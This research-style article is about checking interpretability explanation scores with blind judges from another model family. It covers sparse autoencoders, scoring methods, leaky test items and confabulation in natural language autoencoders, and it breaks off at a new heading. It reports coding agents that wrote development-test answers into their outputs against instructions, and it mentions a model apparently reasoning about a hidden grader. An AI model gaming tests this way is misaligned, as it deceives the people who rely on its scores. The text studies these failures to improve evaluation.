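# Validating interpretability claims with blind judges from a different model family

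## Explanations of a model's internals and the scores given to them

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. Much of this work on large language models involves picking out something inside the model, such as a recurring pattern of numbers, and writing an English sentence that describes what it represents. A model contains far too many such patterns for people to label by hand, so language models write the sentences and also score them.

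A blind judge from a different model family can check the scores given to explanations of a model's internals. Suppose a new method of writing explanations scores higher than an old one. A language model from another developer, which had no part in the scoring, then compares the two methods' explanations without being told which method produced each one.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

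A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every token and every layer the model holds a long list of numbers, and that list is an activation. Anthropic (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, compares activations to neural activity in a brain: they carry what the model is working with, but nobody can read them directly. (Anthropic is the developer of the Claude models.)

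A neuron is a unit whose output is one number. Most neurons are hard to explain individually because the same neuron is active on several unrelated kinds of text. Many researchers now work from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions. It learns to copy an activation through a wide middle layer in which almost every entry is zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for these networks, write the basic version as

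$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is the copy, and the network learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises a bad copy, the second penalises activity in the middle layer, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The entries of $h$ are the features. Each is tied to one direction in the target model (the model under study) and is active on only some inputs. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders with fewer than 60 features active at a time, including one with 131,000 features in total.

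Training gives each feature a number but no name, so a person or a model has to name it based on the text on which it is active.

### The explainer and the scorer

The usual way of naming parts of a model's internals goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and then score the explanations. According to OpenAI's page of the same title, this covered 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 of the explanations scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

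Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to explain sparse autoencoder features in much larger numbers. They first ran the target model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed 40 passages of 32 tokens each to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. In the prompt, they marked the active tokens, listed how strongly the feature responded to them, and asked for a concise description of what the passages had in common. The explainer described one feature as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence."

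The scorer then receives the explanation and a set of passages, without the feature's activations on them, and predicts where the feature is active. A good explanation should let a reader who knows nothing else about the feature make good predictions. The automatic score measures how often the predictions are right, or how close they are to the actual activations.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

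In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations over all tokens in the test passages. With $a_i$ for the true activation at token $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ for the prediction, and bars for averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}} .$$

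An $r$ of 1 means that the predictions have a perfect positive linear relation to the feature, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect $r$, so doubling all of them leaves it unchanged.

In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature, without having to identify the token responsible. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, describes detection as easier than simulation and says smaller, faster models can do it reliably. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B, at 100 passages per feature, costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper of two ways of running simulation.

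Detection and fuzzing both produce yes-or-no answers, which leaves the matter of how to count them. Plain accuracy is a poor choice for text as it naturally occurs. By Paulo and colleagues' estimate a feature is active in less than 0.01% of the relevant passages, so a scorer that always answered "no" would almost never be wrong. Balanced accuracy, which Chen (2026) defines for this setting in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the two kinds of passage equal weight:

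$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{active}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{inactive}]\Big).$$

The first term is the share of active passages for which the scorer outputs yes, and the second is the share of inactive passages for which it outputs no. In fuzzing, correctly and incorrectly marked passages replace the active and inactive ones. A scorer that always outputs no now gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and a perfect scorer gets 1.

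The three scores can differ widely for the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, whose explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and scores 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. When a sentence comes with the word "is" already marked, the scorer can easily classify it as a verb of this sort. Without the mark, the explanation is nearly useless because so many sentences contain such a verb. Another explanation, about URLs with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer must identify which part of the URL activates the feature.

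The scores still have some value. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations matched the passages they were meant to describe. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so explanations with higher scores usually got higher human ratings, though with many exceptions. An automatic score depends on the scorer as well as the explanation. Smaller scorers gave lower fuzzing and detection scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70B did.

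### Natural language autoencoders

A newer kind of explanation describes an activation directly in English, without a dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to write these descriptions, which are a few paragraphs long. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people or models label a sparse autoencoder's components after training, whereas in this method the English description replaces the code itself.

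The method uses two models that start from the target model's weights. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token, whose numerical representation is replaced with the activation, and generates a text of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off at the layer the activation came from, receives only that text and produces a new activation. The researchers train both models to reduce the squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. They train the reconstructor by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a larger reward for a smaller distance.

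Plain copies of the target model could not do this without training, because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word and produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. After the full training, the explanations contain much more than summary. Given a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the explanation at the line break indicated a plan to end the next line with "rabbit", before the target model had written any of that line.

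The automatic score here is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2} .$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$, so an FVE of 0 means the text was no more useful than that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. A replication on a Qwen model in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reached 0.70, so its error was 30% of the error from guessing the average.

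The reconstructor acts as the scorer, but unlike in detection or fuzzing, its score is also the reward used to train the explainer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They rely on the initial training and a penalty on drifting too far from it to keep the explanations in ordinary English.

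Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that researchers have already used explanations of a model's internals during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output had mentioned. Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong, and that a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch than one about the original text, which anyone can check.

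### An invented example

A hypothetical research team has a new method for explaining sparse autoencoder features. For one feature, the old method gives the explanation "references to money", and the new method gives "money that someone owes, such as loans, overdue bills and court-ordered payments". The team tests both explanations by detection on the same 20 passages, 10 in which the feature is active and 10 in which it is not.

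With the old explanation the scorer is right on 8 of the active passages and 7 of the inactive ones. With the new explanation it is right on 9 and 8:

$$\mathrm{BA}_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{8}{10} + \tfrac{7}{10}\right) = 0.75, \qquad \mathrm{BA}_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{9}{10} + \tfrac{8}{10}\right) = 0.85 .$$

The difference is two passages, which could easily be luck. So the team repeats the test on 200 features, each with its own 10 active and 10 inactive passages. The scorer is right on 3,000 of the 4,000 passages with the old method, an average of 0.75, and on 3,400 with the new one, an average of 0.85. These scores are ordinary for the field. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for instance, reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing.

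The gain is now unlikely to be luck, but the team has shown only that one model makes better predictions from the new explanations on one set of passages. This doesn't establish that the explanations are truer or more useful descriptions of the features, which is what the team would like to claim. The feature may really track debts, or the new method may tend to produce lists of examples, which help this scorer match words. Chen even found test sets on which a rule could score well without using the explanation.

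The worry grows the more a team tunes the new method. A team that tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the best detection score has selected for whatever the scorer rates highly, not only for good descriptions. Paulo and colleagues propose using such scores as feedback for training explainers, and natural language autoencoders are already trained this way.

The scorer uses an explanation to answer questions about passages, whereas a blind judge compares two explanations of the same feature, alongside evidence of what the feature responds to, and picks the one that describes it better. The judge does not know which method produced each explanation, so it cannot favour one for being labelled as new. Using a judge from a different model family guards against habits it might otherwise share with the explainer or the scorer, including what *Who Judges Matters* (2026) calls family-conditioned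 preference, the extra support a judge gives to candidates from its own family. If this judge also prefers the new explanations, the team has a second piece of evidence that does not come from the scorer it tuned against.

### Who fills the four roles

Any check of this kind involves four roles: target model, explainer, scorer and judge. A team can use the same model for more than one role, which is cheaper and more convenient than using four different models.

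| Work | Target model | Explainer | Scorer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | none |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | mainly Llama 3.1 70B | mainly Llama 3.1 70B | none, but people rated 81 explanations |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | verbalizer made from Claude Opus 4.6 | reconstructor made from Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, checking claims against the text |
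| Invented team | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen | not yet chosen |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use one model family for all four roles. The verbalizer and reconstructor have to start from the target model, but the judge could have come from another family. In other work, the explainer and scorer are the same model. In *SAEBench*, the model that writes a description also makes predictions from it, and in *Group-SAE* (2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash does both. Karvonen and colleagues call their model an "LLM judge", but it acts as a scorer because it predicts which passages activate the feature.

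Some teams do separate the roles of explainer and scorer. For *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each wrote descriptions and tested the other's. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses Mistral-7B and GPT-5.6 Sol as both explainers and judges, and the effect under study appears in all four combinations. Swapping models makes it less likely that a result depends on one model's quirks. In the Qwen and Mistral case, though, the second model is still a scorer, so the test measures whether another model can predict from the description, but not which of two descriptions a reader who could see the evidence would choose.

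Of these, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closest to a blind judgement. It tests whether a more efficient type of autoencoder still finds interpretable features. The researchers took 25 features from each of three autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and gave all 75 anonymous numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, neither related to Pythia, saw the 15 passages on which each feature was most active and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the passages shared a theme. The rank correlation between the two judges' ratings was 0.74, and one version of the more efficient autoencoder was statistically indistinguishable from the standard one. However, the judges rated features and did not compare competing explanations. The invented team would have to show its judge both explanations of each feature, 200 pairs in all, and hide which method produced each one.

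## How a score can rise when the explanations have not improved

The invented team's average score rose from 0.75 to 0.85, but better explanations are only one possible cause. The test items may contain clues to the right answers, or the team may have changed some other setting between the two measurements. The score may depend on something other than the quality of the description. If the team tuned its method against the scorer, it may just have found wording that this scorer handles well.

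### Test items that give away the answer

In fuzzing, the scorer should need the explanation to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. Chen tested how well a simple rule could do this without the explanation. The test items came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts sparse autoencoder features with their explanations and scores. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small and the site's 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for them, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models, which had the explanations, averaged 0.838.

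The rule works because of the way the software builds the items:

1. For each feature, the software collects 20 passages in which the feature is active and 5 in which it is not.
2. It cuts each active passage down to 17 tokens around the token where the feature is strongest. In 91.3% of active passages, that puts the strongest token exactly in the middle, in ninth place.
3. In an active passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's maximum. The strongest token always qualifies, so the marks nearly always include the ninth token.
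4. An inactive passage has no activations to go by, so the software picks tokens at random. But it resets its random number generator to the same seed every time. The marks therefore fall in the same places in every inactive passage, and those places almost never include the ninth token.

The rule outputs yes if the ninth token has a mark and no if it doesn't. It ignores the explanation and even the words of the passage.

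The number of marks is also a clue. Inactive passages in these runs average 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9, and a rule that uses only the count scores 0.969. The clues differ between pipelines. In newer Neuronpedia runs for 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, the passages are 127 tokens long and the strongest token can be anywhere, so the ninth-token clue has no equivalent. A rule based on the middle token scores only 0.552, but the count rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers. EleutherAI's current software, delphi, always marks the token at index 24 of an inactive passage, and a rule that outputs yes only when that token is unmarked scores 0.978.

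Chen also derives a ceiling for any rule $g$ that uses only the marks:

$$\mathrm{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big).$$

$P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of mark patterns in active and inactive passages. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When they are identical, no such rule can beat 0.5. A team could make them identical by copying the mark patterns of active passages onto inactive ones. Chen derived this repair but did not build items with it.

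The figure of 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia does not store which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks in inactive passages were instead placed at random, the ninth-token rule gets 0.880. That is still above 0.838 on average, but the rule beats the stored scorer in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance (p = 0.16). The count rule's 0.969 is more secure because it doesn't depend on where the marks fall.

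It is also unclear whether the language models used these clues. Among the first 50 features, Chen found 16 items per scorer on which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. The three scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active passages in this group and rejected all 5 inactive ones, so they were mostly not following the rule, though 16 items are too few to be conclusive. The scorers may still have used the mark count. They did somewhat better on features where the count rule did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but features that respond to a few sharply defined tokens may just be easier for both the scorers and the count rule.

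Chen then checked whether the position clue changes which features score highest. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed options instead of writing text, ran simulation for 49 features on the stored passages and again on ordinary web text cut at random points. Its average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the new passages were also longer and had a different mix of active and inactive text. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.732, and Chen could not show that the clue had changed the ranking. This is only weak evidence that the ranking was unaffected, because in a trial on synthetic rankings the test detected no effect until the clue's weight in the score reached 0.6.

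In a related test, which matters for comparing methods, Chen scored 105 explanations of the same 49 features, at least two for each. The explanation that scored best on the stored passages also scored best on the new ones for 36 of the 49 features. But the best-scoring explanation differed between two halves of a single set about as often as it did between the two sets. The scorer had too few passages per feature to reliably pick the better of two explanations, even within one set.

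If a team tests both methods on the same items with the same scorer, a clue in the marks will often raise both scores without favouring either. The risk is greater when the old score comes from an earlier version of the pipeline with different clues. Tuning could also find wording that steers the scorer towards a clue. For example, an explanation that begins "a single word" might lead the scorer to reject passages with several marks. Those passages are mostly inactive, so rejecting them would raise the score whatever the feature represents.

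The invented team used detection, where the scorer sees no marks, so neither rule applies. But Chen found another leak in delphi that also affects detection. The software uses the same seed to draw the explainer's examples and the test passages, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. This would favour a method that copies specific words from its examples over one that describes what they have in common.

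Simulation has a different weakness. The test set for each neuron in OpenAI's original release mixes passages that activate the neuron strongly with random ones, and the score is a correlation over all their tokens together. A scorer can therefore do well by predicting which passages are active overall, even if it can't find the right tokens within them. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

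$$r = \sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat{s})}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{s\,\hat{s}}\;r_{\text{between}} .$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between passage averages. $s$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{s}$ is the same share for the predictions. The release lists the five strongest passages first, and a rule that predicts activity on those five and nowhere else scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it can't have used this rule, but the result shows that a predictor can outscore GPT-4 without locating the active tokens within a passage.

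In the same data, a score rose although the explanations did not change. Chen gave Jev the explanations that GPT-4 had written for 400 neurons, and Jev scored 0.197 on the passages where GPT-4 had scored 0.160. About 0.027 of the 0.037 gain came from the second term, which concerns whole passages.

Chen's remedy is to report every score next to the best explanation-free baseline, which is the best score any rule of this kind gets on the same items. A score counts as evidence about the explanation only if it beats that baseline and falls to the baseline or below when the scorer is given another feature's explanation. With good items, a scorer can still beat the baseline by a wide margin. On the web text cut at random points, the best fixed-position rule scored 0.015, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and Jev 0.331.

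### Settings elsewhere in the pipeline

Even with sound test items, a score depends on choices unrelated to the method under test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measures how much by explaining and scoring features from two target models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one setting at a time. The researchers used four corpora: the Pile (a mixed collection of text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and code from GitHub. They made five random draws of 10 passages from the 100 that activate each feature most, used two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini), and wrote three paraphrases of each explanation. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

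If a score measures a stable property of a feature, a feature that scores high under one setting should also score high under another. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses this as

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across settings. An ICC of 1 means that the setting makes no difference, and an ICC near 0 means that knowing a feature's score under one setting is almost no help in predicting it under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By the convention that van der Ben and colleagues follow, values under 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. In each cell below, the figure for Pythia comes first and the figure for Apertus second.

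| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 |
| Draw of passages | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 |

Rewording an explanation has little effect on simulation and detection scores but a large effect on fuzzing scores, which is a bad sign because a score should depend on the explanation's meaning. The ICC is low across corpora partly because a feature that responds to program code will naturally look different on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The ICC is also poor for every score when different passages are drawn, even though all the passages come from the same corpus and activate the feature strongly.

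The explainer also writes a new explanation for each new draw, so some of this variation could reflect real differences in quality. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the explanations' wording across draws using two standard measures of text similarity, and found that it stayed highly similar while the scores changed. But those measures are coarse. They would probably also rate "references to money" and "money that someone owes" as similar, and the invented team's claim depends entirely on the difference between them.

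Another analysis split the variance of the scores by source. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of passages accounted for 59% and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. The autoencoder type's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. These shares are approximate because the researchers did not run every combination of settings.

Averages over many features are steadier than scores for single features. Across the four corpora, Pythia's average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688, while its average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. On these figures, changing the corpus alone would not produce the invented team's gain of 0.10 in detection, but it could produce a gain of that size in simulation. Lists of the best features are much less stable. For simulation and detection, the top ten features under one draw overlapped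 with the top ten under another about as much as two random selections would, or less. If a paper illustrates its method with its top-scoring features, those features may have ranked highest by chance in one draw.

The study compared types of autoencoder, not methods of writing explanations, and used one scorer and one layer of each target model. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases that it later scored, which may make the scores look more robust to rewording than they are. The researchers describe simulation as a token-by-token score, but their printed prompt calls for one number per text, so the simulation figures may not apply to the procedure of Bills and colleagues.

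A new method often comes with a newer explainer or a different way of choosing passages. If the team copies the old method's score from an earlier paper, the gain includes the effects of all these changes. The team can avoid this by rerunning the old method with the same corpus, passages and explainer. Using the same passages for both methods removes some of the chance variation, but one set may still happen to suit one method better. Van der Ben and colleagues also recommend repeating the whole evaluation on several independent draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning.

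### An objective that rewards something else

The automatic score for natural language autoencoders measures how well a second model can rebuild an activation from its text explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training on this score to reduce false claims, because removing a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But false claims did not become less common. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026).

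To see what was changing, Lek and colleagues set up three separate judges and limited what each could see.

The utility judge receives an explanation and a multiple-choice question, but not the source text that the target model was reading. Some questions are about properties of the source, such as its topic, language or tense. For others, the judge has to pick the real continuation from ten options, or decide whether the target model went on to answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. A correct answer means the explanation carries information about the activation.

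The source-support judge receives the source text and the explanation. It splits the explanation into claims and labels each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported, quoting the source for the first two labels. Assertion risk is the share of claims labeled contradicted or unsupported. The judge skips claims about future text and hidden computation, so assertion risk measures source support, not faithfulness.

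The writing judge receives only the explanation. It counts unclear wording, contradictions, and repetition or filler, and it has to quote the words at fault.

One example shows why the judges need different information. In the source, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation for Qwen gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Scott Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge flags the names because the source contradicts them. The writing judge isn't given the right name, but it flags the explanation for giving incompatible ones. If the explanation had used one wrong name throughout, the writing judge would have had no such conflict to flag. The invented names may still help reconstruction because they convey that the passage reveals someone's real name.

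A good topic description could be enough to answer many of the utility questions, so Lek and colleagues added a harder test. They paired each source with a closely related one that gives a different answer to some question. In "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for instance, the words are the same, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is different. An explanation made from the wrong member of the pair is called a hard negative. The measure is

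$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})},$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $z_{\text{matched}}$ is the explanation of the right source and $z_{\text{hard}}$ is the hard negative. The probabilities are the judge's. An explanation that says only that someone lent a book scores 0, and one that correctly identifies the lender scores above 0.

This separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats (units of natural logarithm) to 1.2–2.4 nats within the first few hundred training updates. The explanations did carry more specific information, but most of the rise came from hard negatives becoming more misleading. The benefit of having the right explanation rather than none grew from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49 nats. The maximum possible benefit was about 0.69 nats, because the judge was at chance between two answers without an explanation.

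Meanwhile the explanations got worse in other respects. Lek and colleagues combined assertion risk $R$ and writing defects $D$ into one index, each relative to its value at the start of reinforcement learning:

$$I(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right].$$

The correlation between this index and the fraction of variance explained was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index averages two problems, so these figures don't describe either one separately. They also come from successive checkpoints of one training run per model, and any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction must bring these defects. At the end of training, the explanations for the three models had assertion risks between 77.8% and 83.7%. The four autoencoders Anthropic released were no better,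 with risks between 76.3% and 92.6%, even though the utility judge picked the right continuation from their explanations at least 96.6% of the time.

Changing the objective gives stronger evidence that the objective is at fault. In the usual training, the reconstructor has to commit to a single guess. If activations have length 1 and $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit an explanation $z$, the smallest expected error for one guess is

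$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert .$$

The error depends only on the average of the activations that an explanation leaves possible. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The error therefore stays at 2, and the explanation gets no reward for being informative.

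Lek and colleagues designed an alternative, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, the explanation "east or west" now reduces the error because it rules out north. The reward adds up these errors over many levels of noise. The table compares the two objectives at the checkpoints the researchers selected for high utility.

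| Target model | Objective | Classification accuracy | Assertion risk | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | single guess | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | single guess | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | single guess | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

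Classification accuracy hardly changes, while assertion risk falls by 8.5 to 17 percentage points. But with Flow-NLA, the score for predicting the target model's behaviour on Apertus fell from 73.6 to 69.6. Well over half of Flow-NLA's claims are still unsupported, and its reward still doesn't check claims against the source. Lek and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the whole improvement to the objective because the runs also differed in other ways.

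All of these measurements come from one judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its developer did not make any of the target models, which removes one obvious source of bias, but no second judge checked its verdicts. If DeepSeek is too strict about what counts as support, every assertion risk in the table is too high, but the comparisons may still hold. It would be more serious if the style of the explanations affected DeepSeek's verdicts. Training may make explanations more specific, and a judge that too often marks specific claims as unsupported would then report a rise in unsupported claims even if accuracy had stayed the same.

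### Tuning against the scorer

When natural language autoencoders are trained, an algorithm optimizes the score. A researcher or an AI agent can do the same by trying one version of a method after another. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) set this up deliberately in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, where they asked coding agents to invent new statistical models for predicting a number from a table of data. Each model had to predict well and print a description of itself that a language model could understand. This task differs from explaining activations, but the automatic score works on the same principle as simulation. GPT-4o received only the printed description and answered questions about how the model behaves.

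A model fitted to data might print the equation y = 2.98\*x0 + 1.97\*x1 + 0.03\*x2 + 0.01, and GPT-4o would have to work out the model's prediction when x0 = 2 and the other inputs are zero. Singh and colleagues wrote 200 such tests and split them at random. The agents, Claude Code and Codex, could use 43 while developing their models, and the other 157 stayed hidden until the end. The agents produced 467 models over nine runs.

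Some of these models did well on the 43 development tests and much worse on the hidden ones. This was most prominent in the run with Codex at its highest reasoning effort. When the researchers inspected the suspicious models, they found that many printed the answers to the development tests in their own descriptions, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden. Without the hidden tests, the models would have looked like the most understandable in the collection.

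Most of the models' scores were not inflated in this way. After Singh and colleagues removed the suspicious group, the correlation between development and hidden scores was 0.65 across 228 models. This somewhat overstates how well development scores track hidden scores, because removing cases where two measurements disagree makes the rest agree better. Still, some of the progress was real. One model, HingeEBM, predicted almost as well as the best existing method in the comparison and passed 71% of the hidden tests, compared with 17% for that method.

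A research team can get a milder version of the same problem without any cheating. Suppose the invented team tries twenty prompts that are in fact equally good, each with a true accuracy of 0.75. On 4,000 passages, the standard error of each measured average is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{4000}} \approx 0.007 .$$

The best of twenty such measurements will on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high, so the winning prompt appears to gain about 0.013. If the team tunes on only 20 features, with 400 passages, the apparent gain is about 0.04. These figures treat all the measurements as independent, but passages for the same feature share an explanation, and the prompts share passages. This kind of gain would disappear if the team tested the winning prompt on new features.

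If the team has found a style that the scorer always rewards, the score will hold up on fresh features even if the descriptions are no more accurate. Lists of examples that help the scorer match words, for instance, will also work on new features. Replacing the scorer is a better test. Singh and colleagues rescored 41 models with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85. GPT-5.4 was stricter, often because it declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information. GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was sometimes right, so part of its score was due to luck.

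But these 41 models came from a run with Claude, not the Codex run with the worst cheating, so the check doesn't show whether a new scorer would have exposed the recited answers. It probably wouldn't have on the development tests, since a description that contains the answer to a question will help any model that reads it. Singh and colleagues suggest keeping the tests behind an interface, so that the agent can get a score without seeing the questions or answers.

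### What a blind judge can catch

A blind judge is most useful when the objective rewards the wrong thing. Lek and colleagues' results show that an automatic score and the quality of the text can move in opposite directions, and a judge can notice this by reading the explanations. It needs the source text, or the passages that activate the feature, because without that evidence a fluent false claim looks the same as a true one. The judge can also catch a style that appeals to a particular scorer, if it does not share that preference and the team has not used it for tuning.

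Recited answers are harder to detect. A judge might notice an odd list of specific words in an explanation, but if those words come from the passages the judge was given as evidence, the explanation will seem unusually accurate. Hidden test items are the reliable defence, and the judge's evidence should come from passages that neither the explainer nor the team has used.

If test items contain clues to their answers, the remedy is to repair the items and add a baseline without explanations. The judge does not answer the yes-or-no questions that contain the clues, so the clues cannot help it reach a verdict. If the whole gain came from a clue, the judge should have no consistent preference between the methods. But a judge that missed a real difference could also show no consistent preference, so this result cannot establish that the items were faulty. A clear preference for the new explanations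 would not confirm the score either, because they could be slightly better while most of the measured gain comes from the clue. Running Chen's rules on the same items shows whether the clue produced the gain, without further calls to a language model.

A judge is least helpful for ruling out pipeline settings as the cause of a higher score. If the invented team switched to a stronger explainer when it introduced its new method, the new explanations may well be better, and the judge will be right to prefer them. But the improvement would be wrongly credited to the method. The judge's preference may also depend on which passages were drawn if it sees only a single draw. The team has to rerun the old method under the new settings and repeat the comparison on several draws before it can treat the judge's preference as evidence about the method itself.

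## Choosing a judge, and what a different model family removes

A judge can be biased even when the method that produced each explanation is hidden. It may share a developer, a parent model or training data with a model that produced the explanations or the scores, and this can affect its verdicts. The invented team used Qwen as the target model, explainer and scorer, so a Qwen judge would be related to all three.

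### Kinship with the explainer, the scorer and the target model

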